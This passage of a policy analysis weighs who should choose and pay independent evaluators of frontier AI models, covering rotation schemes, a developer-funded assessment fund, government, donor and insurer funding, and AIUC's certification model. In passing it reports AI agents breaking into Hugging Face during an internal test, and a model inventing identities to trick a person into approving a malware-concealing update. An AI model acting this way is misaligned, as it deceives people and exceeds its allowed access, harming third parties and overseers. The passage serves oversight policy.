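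Mandatory rotation lets the developer choose the next evaluator, and a specialty with only two or three qualified firms would soon run out of them. A regulator's veto would exclude plainly unsuitable evaluators, as the SEC could do with Egan-Jones's consultant, but the developer could still pick the most lenient of the acceptable ones.

The assigner could instead name three evaluators, let the developer strike one, and draw one of the remaining two by lot. If the developer always struck the strictest, the average bias would be half as large as if the developer chose the most lenient.

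The European Union comes closest to being able to assign a second opinion now. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate a serious risk. This power covers only particular investigations, so assigning evaluators to every model would probably need new legislation. The EU's voluntary code of practice also asks developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, as Fortune reported.

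California could refuse to designate weak IVOs, which would give it something like a veto. Its criteria might also require IVOs to accept spot checks by a second evaluator, if the state's lawyers think the statute allows it, but developers could still choose not to be audited. Illinois requires audits, but its law does not appear to let the state choose the auditor, so the legislature would have to amend it before the state could assign one.

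The US government has no general power to send an evaluator into an AI company. It could ask the developers that have agreements with CAISI to accept an evaluator that CAISI picks. Thomas argues that the president could also use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilization, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust law. Federal agencies could then buy only from companies that met the resulting standards, which could include accepting an assigned evaluator. A developer that did not need government contracts could still refuse. The FRONTIER Act would give evaluators a right of access, but it would also require each developer to retain its own IVO. Congress would have to rewrite that clause before anyone else could choose the evaluator.

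## Could users, insurers or governments pay AI evaluators?

Even if a third party assigned the evaluator, the developer being evaluated would probably pay the fee. Business customers, taxpayers, donors, insurers or a fund shared by developers could pay instead, and some already do. These payers want to know different things about a model, and some would sometimes prefer a pass to an accurate answer.

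### Business customers

Companies that build AI into their own services bear most of the loss when it fails. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A company that paid $200,000 in that period could recover at most $200,000 of a $5 million loss caused by its chatbot. Developers do protect customers against claims that a model infringed copyright, but not against claims for injury, defamation or discrimination.

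A customer, or an evaluator it hires, can use the customer's own documents and policies to test whether a released model invents facts, leaks data or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. Unlike METR, customers and their evaluators usually have no access to raw reasoning, versions without guardrails or unreleased models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test with the guardrails switched off, which no customer could have observed. An August 2026 commentary in Fortune complained that the public sees only what the developers choose to disclose.

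The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco startup, comes close to selling evaluations to users. It certifies and insures AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Its founders said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence* that some clients are businesses that build agents for their own use. But most clients seem to be sellers of agents that want a certificate to win customers. AIUC was also experimenting with certificates for a single deployment, such as one bank's use of a voice agent under the bank's policies. Prices run from five to six figures.

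Competitors can't easily free-ride on a test of one bank's chatbot, because the results mostly don't apply to their own chatbots. But a general finding about a model is as easy to pass on as a bond rating, so customers would probably pay too little for it.

Customers also have little reason to pay for tests of harm to other people. LawAI makes this point by comparing AI with electrical goods, which Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests at the manufacturer's expense. UL's arrangement works because a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might burn. Hugging Face, by contrast, had no contract with OpenAI. A bank would pay to learn whether its chatbot gives wrong answers about mortgages, but is unlikely to pay to learn whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

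A customer may even prefer a generous verdict. If a bank allows only certified AI agents and a manager has already chosen a cheap supplier, the manager needs the certificate more than the information in it. Insurers can have a similar incentive when they buy bonds, because a better grade lowers the capital they must hold. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) quotes a critic who sees "massive growth in small rating agencies ticking the box for compliance". The industry responds that insurers judge the ratings for themselves and often run their own checks. A bank could also say that it makes its own judgement about its chatbot, but that would not help people whose data the chatbot leaked.

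### A fund that developers pay into

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose an "AI Assessment Fund" that would stand between developers and their evaluators. It would work as follows:

1. Leading developers pay in a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. Donors can add to the fund.
2. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brings the first members together and provides the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund that it already has.
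3. An independent nonprofit runs the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
4. The fund sets entry requirements for evaluators, approves test methods, and selects and pays the evaluators.
5. An evaluator that works with a single developer moves on after a set period.

Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. They put the largest developers' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion a year, so 0.05% of that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each. That would pay for the ten-person team per developer costed earlier.

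Capital spending is an awkward basis for the levy because a developer that rents its computing power has little capital spending and would pay little, even if it trained some of the most capable models. A levy set as a share of all computing spending would be fairer.

The bigger weakness is that developers would join voluntarily. A developer that disliked the fund's evaluators could stop paying, and one that never joined would still benefit from better test methods and greater public trust in the industry. The plan calls for evaluators to have sufficient access, through secure test environments and encrypted analysis, but gives the fund no way to make developers provide it. It also doesn't specify who would receive an unfavourable report.

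Evaluators could also become dependent on the fund, since it might provide nearly all their income. Members would have some reason to want strict evaluation, because a disaster at one developer could bring public anger and regulation on all of them. But they would have less reason to publicize a weakness that all their models share, and industry would have a say in which test methods the fund approves. A law that made contributions and access compulsory would keep developers from leaving, and a board without industry members would reduce industry's influence over methods.

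### Taxpayers

In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. Leading developers agreed at a summit that November to let governments test models before release, but the commitment has no legal force. A government body still appeals to developers because it doesn't compete with them and can draw on secret intelligence about hackers and weapons.

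Public funding suits research that benefits everyone, because taxation stops citizens from free-riding. Countries can still free-ride on one another. For example, AI developers' customers worldwide benefit from tests that British taxpayers fund.

A government evaluator is also freer to publish findings that embarrass developers. In 2026, the UK institute disclosed unsanctioned activity by OpenAI and Anthropic models in 10 of 122 test runs, according to CSIS. In one run, a model invented identities to trick a person into approving a software update that concealed malware.

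A government evaluator's priorities, however, can change with the government's. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. After President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI, the US Commerce Department also renamed its safety institute that year, calling it CAISI and focusing it on standards and national security.

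Governments may also care more about growing their AI industry than about accurate tests. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies told insurers to support AI and other priority technologies, in guidelines that presented insurance as a way to speed up adoption. In the United States, Trump has rejected new safeguards, but his Super Intelligence Force warned developers on October 9, 2026 that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

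A levy could make a public evaluator less dependent on annual budgets. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory AI disaster insurance programme in which developers would pay a fee for each large training run, based mainly on the computing power it used. A similar fee could pay for evaluations.

### Donors

Donors have little to gain when a model passes an evaluation, and they can pay for work that no customer would buy, as they do at METR. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* asks funders to support more independent evaluators, especially nonprofits. Koivula and Tlaie say that philanthropy has helped fill the gap but is too unpredictable and small to sustain the field.

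In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools large donations. If evaluating each developer cost $10 million a year, evaluating five would cost $50 million a year, and the $17 million would last about four months.

A nonprofit with one dominant donor is as vulnerable to pressure as a firm with one dominant client. Donors may also prefer certain results. A donor who fears AI may welcome alarming findings, while one who owns shares in a developer may not. Donations also don't give evaluators access to models, as METR's case shows.

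### Insurers with their own money at stake

LawAI proposes compulsory liability insurance, which pays the people a developer harms, as an alternative to verifiers hired by developers. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the client to a competitor if it overestimates it, whereas an auditor gets its fee either way. The insurer could hire an independent evaluator, which would then answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

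Under this plan the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. It would not have to judge AI models itself. Insurers could demand access and make developers fix problems as a condition of cover, and a developer that refused these terms would be unable to operate legally. If insurance were not required by law, the developer could go uninsured.

Insurers have paid for safety tests in other industries. In 1894, fire insurers backed the bureau that later became UL, because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

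An insurer's interest in safety stops at the limit of its policy, however. If a harm costs *L* and the policy pays at most *K*, the insurer pays

min(*L*, *K*).

Each year, a hypothetical developer has a 2% chance of a $400 million accident and a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The table shows what an insurer should expect to pay per year.

| Most the policy pays | Accidents | Catastrophes | Total |
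|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $6m | $0.3m | $6.3m |
| $20 billion | $8m | $20m | $28m |
| No limit | $8m | $1,000m | $1,008m |

The first row uses OpenAI's reported insurance cover, which CSIS puts at up to $300 million. With that limit, halving the risk of catastrophe would save the insurer $150,000 a year and everyone else about $500 million. A $10 million annual evaluation would cost more than all the claims the insurer expects to pay.

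LawAI accepts that, for extreme risks, insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. It suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. It would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. LawAI adds that ordinary accidents and catastrophes often call for the same preventive measures, such as protecting models from theft or keeping agents inside their test environment. That is plausible for the Hugging Face break-in, but less so for a customer who uses a released model to design a weapon.

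### How AIUC combines tests and cover

AIUC has written a standard for AI agents that covers security, reliability, privacy and other risks. AIUC checks a client's code and policies, then attacks the agent to see whether the safeguards work. The client fixes what it can and AIUC tests again. A certificate lasts a year and requires tests every quarter. The results help insurers set prices when there are few past losses to base them on. AIUC offers each client up to $50 million of cover.

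The interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution, who has invested in AIUC, asked how the company would avoid the race to the bottom that had affected the rating agencies. AIUC's founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, answered that insurance gives the company a financial stake in its own judgments. AIUC does not carry the risk itself. It planned to become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies for established insurers, and its pay would depend on the profit from those policies. Dattani said that AIUC would earn much less or nothing after large losses, and Kvist added that insurers would stop working with it.

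Whether that is enough depends on the size of the stake. Suppose that passing a weak agent raises the chance of a claim of size *C* by *q*, that AIUC loses a share *s* of each claim in reduced pay, and that refusing the certificate would cost it a profit of *F*. Refusing pays when

*s* × *q* × *C* > *F*.

With invented figures of 20% for *s*, 2 percentage points for *q* and $10 million for *C*, leniency costs AIUC $40,000 on average. If the client is worth $100,000 in profit, AIUC still profits from leniency unless it fears losing its insurers. The largest claims add little deterrence, because AIUC's pay can't fall below zero.

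AIUC also has ties to the AI industry. Kvist joined Anthropic as an early product hire in 2022, according to Upstarts Media, and AIUC has written a report with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. So far AIUC has focused on businesses that sell agents rather than on the most dangerous abilities of the underlying models.

### Thin data and missing cover

Insurers usually base prices on past losses, and AI's loss record is short and erratic. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It also reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, found generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of insurability. One reason is that a fault in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders at once.

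LawAI replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a loss record. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years, which was the right order of magnitude, unlike the government's estimate of one in 20,000. Trout works for AIUC, though he finished the underlying research before he joined. Reactors changed much more slowly than AI models do, so the comparison favours the case for insurers.

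Many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, though some insurers have only secured the option to exclude it. Most specialist policies cover no more than $25 million to $50 million. The CSIS study received funding from Fathom, which promotes the independent verifiers that the study recommends as part of the remedy. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some AI claims.

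### Shopping for an insurer

A developer that must buy insurance can collect several quotes and take the cheapest. Suppose an insurer that covered the $400 million accident in full should expect to pay $8 million a year, and insurers' estimates have a standard deviation of $3 million. The lowest of three estimates averages about $5.5 million, by the same arithmetic that gave bond issuers lenient ratings. The advantage of insurance is that the lenient assessor bears the loss, which averages $2.5 million a year. But with a 2% annual chance of an accident, the insurer would wait an average of 50 years to discover its mistake.

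Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of making clients improve their security. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl expects competing AI auditors to put speed and cost ahead of safety in the same way. Trout responds that cyber insurers have recently begun to scan clients' systems continuously and require certain controls.

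Insurers pay for legal liability rather than for harm itself, so they may also prefer spending on lawyers to spending on evaluations. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers kept investigators from sharing findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An insurer and an AI developer could have the same reason to keep a bad evaluation quiet. Uncertainty in American law makes this worse. Eastland reports that it remains unsettled whether the developer or the user must pay when an AI agent causes harm. Trout wants developers to be liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, which would leave insurers less to gain from arguing about fault.

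The largest developers could avoid outside scrutiny through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored using captives. A developer with a captive would choose, pay and own its assessor, so a compulsory insurance scheme would have to exclude captives or require outside insurers to share the risk.

Trout prefers a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its policyholders own. He developed the idea with AIUC's founders in the Lawfare article *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani 2026). The mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Each developer would lose money when the others were careless, and none would control the board alone. But with perhaps five members, the developers could easily agree on standards that none of them found expensive.

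### The five payers compared

| Who pays | Who would choose the evaluator | Who would see an unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | The customer, or a supplier that wants its business | The client, and others if it agrees |
| A fund from developers | The fund | The fund, though the plan leaves publication open |
| Taxpayers | The government, if the developer grants access | The government, which decides what to publish |
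| Donors | Donors choose which evaluators to support, and developers which to admit | The public, except where the developer controls non-public evidence |
| Insurers | The insurer, but the developer chooses the insurer | The insurer and the developer, unless the law requires disclosure |

Customers and insurers have the most dependable reasons to pay, but mainly for tests of ordinary failures. Tests of whether an unreleased model could help cause a catastrophe would depend on funding from donors, taxpayers or a compulsory levy, and the evaluators would still need the developer's permission or a legal right to access the model.
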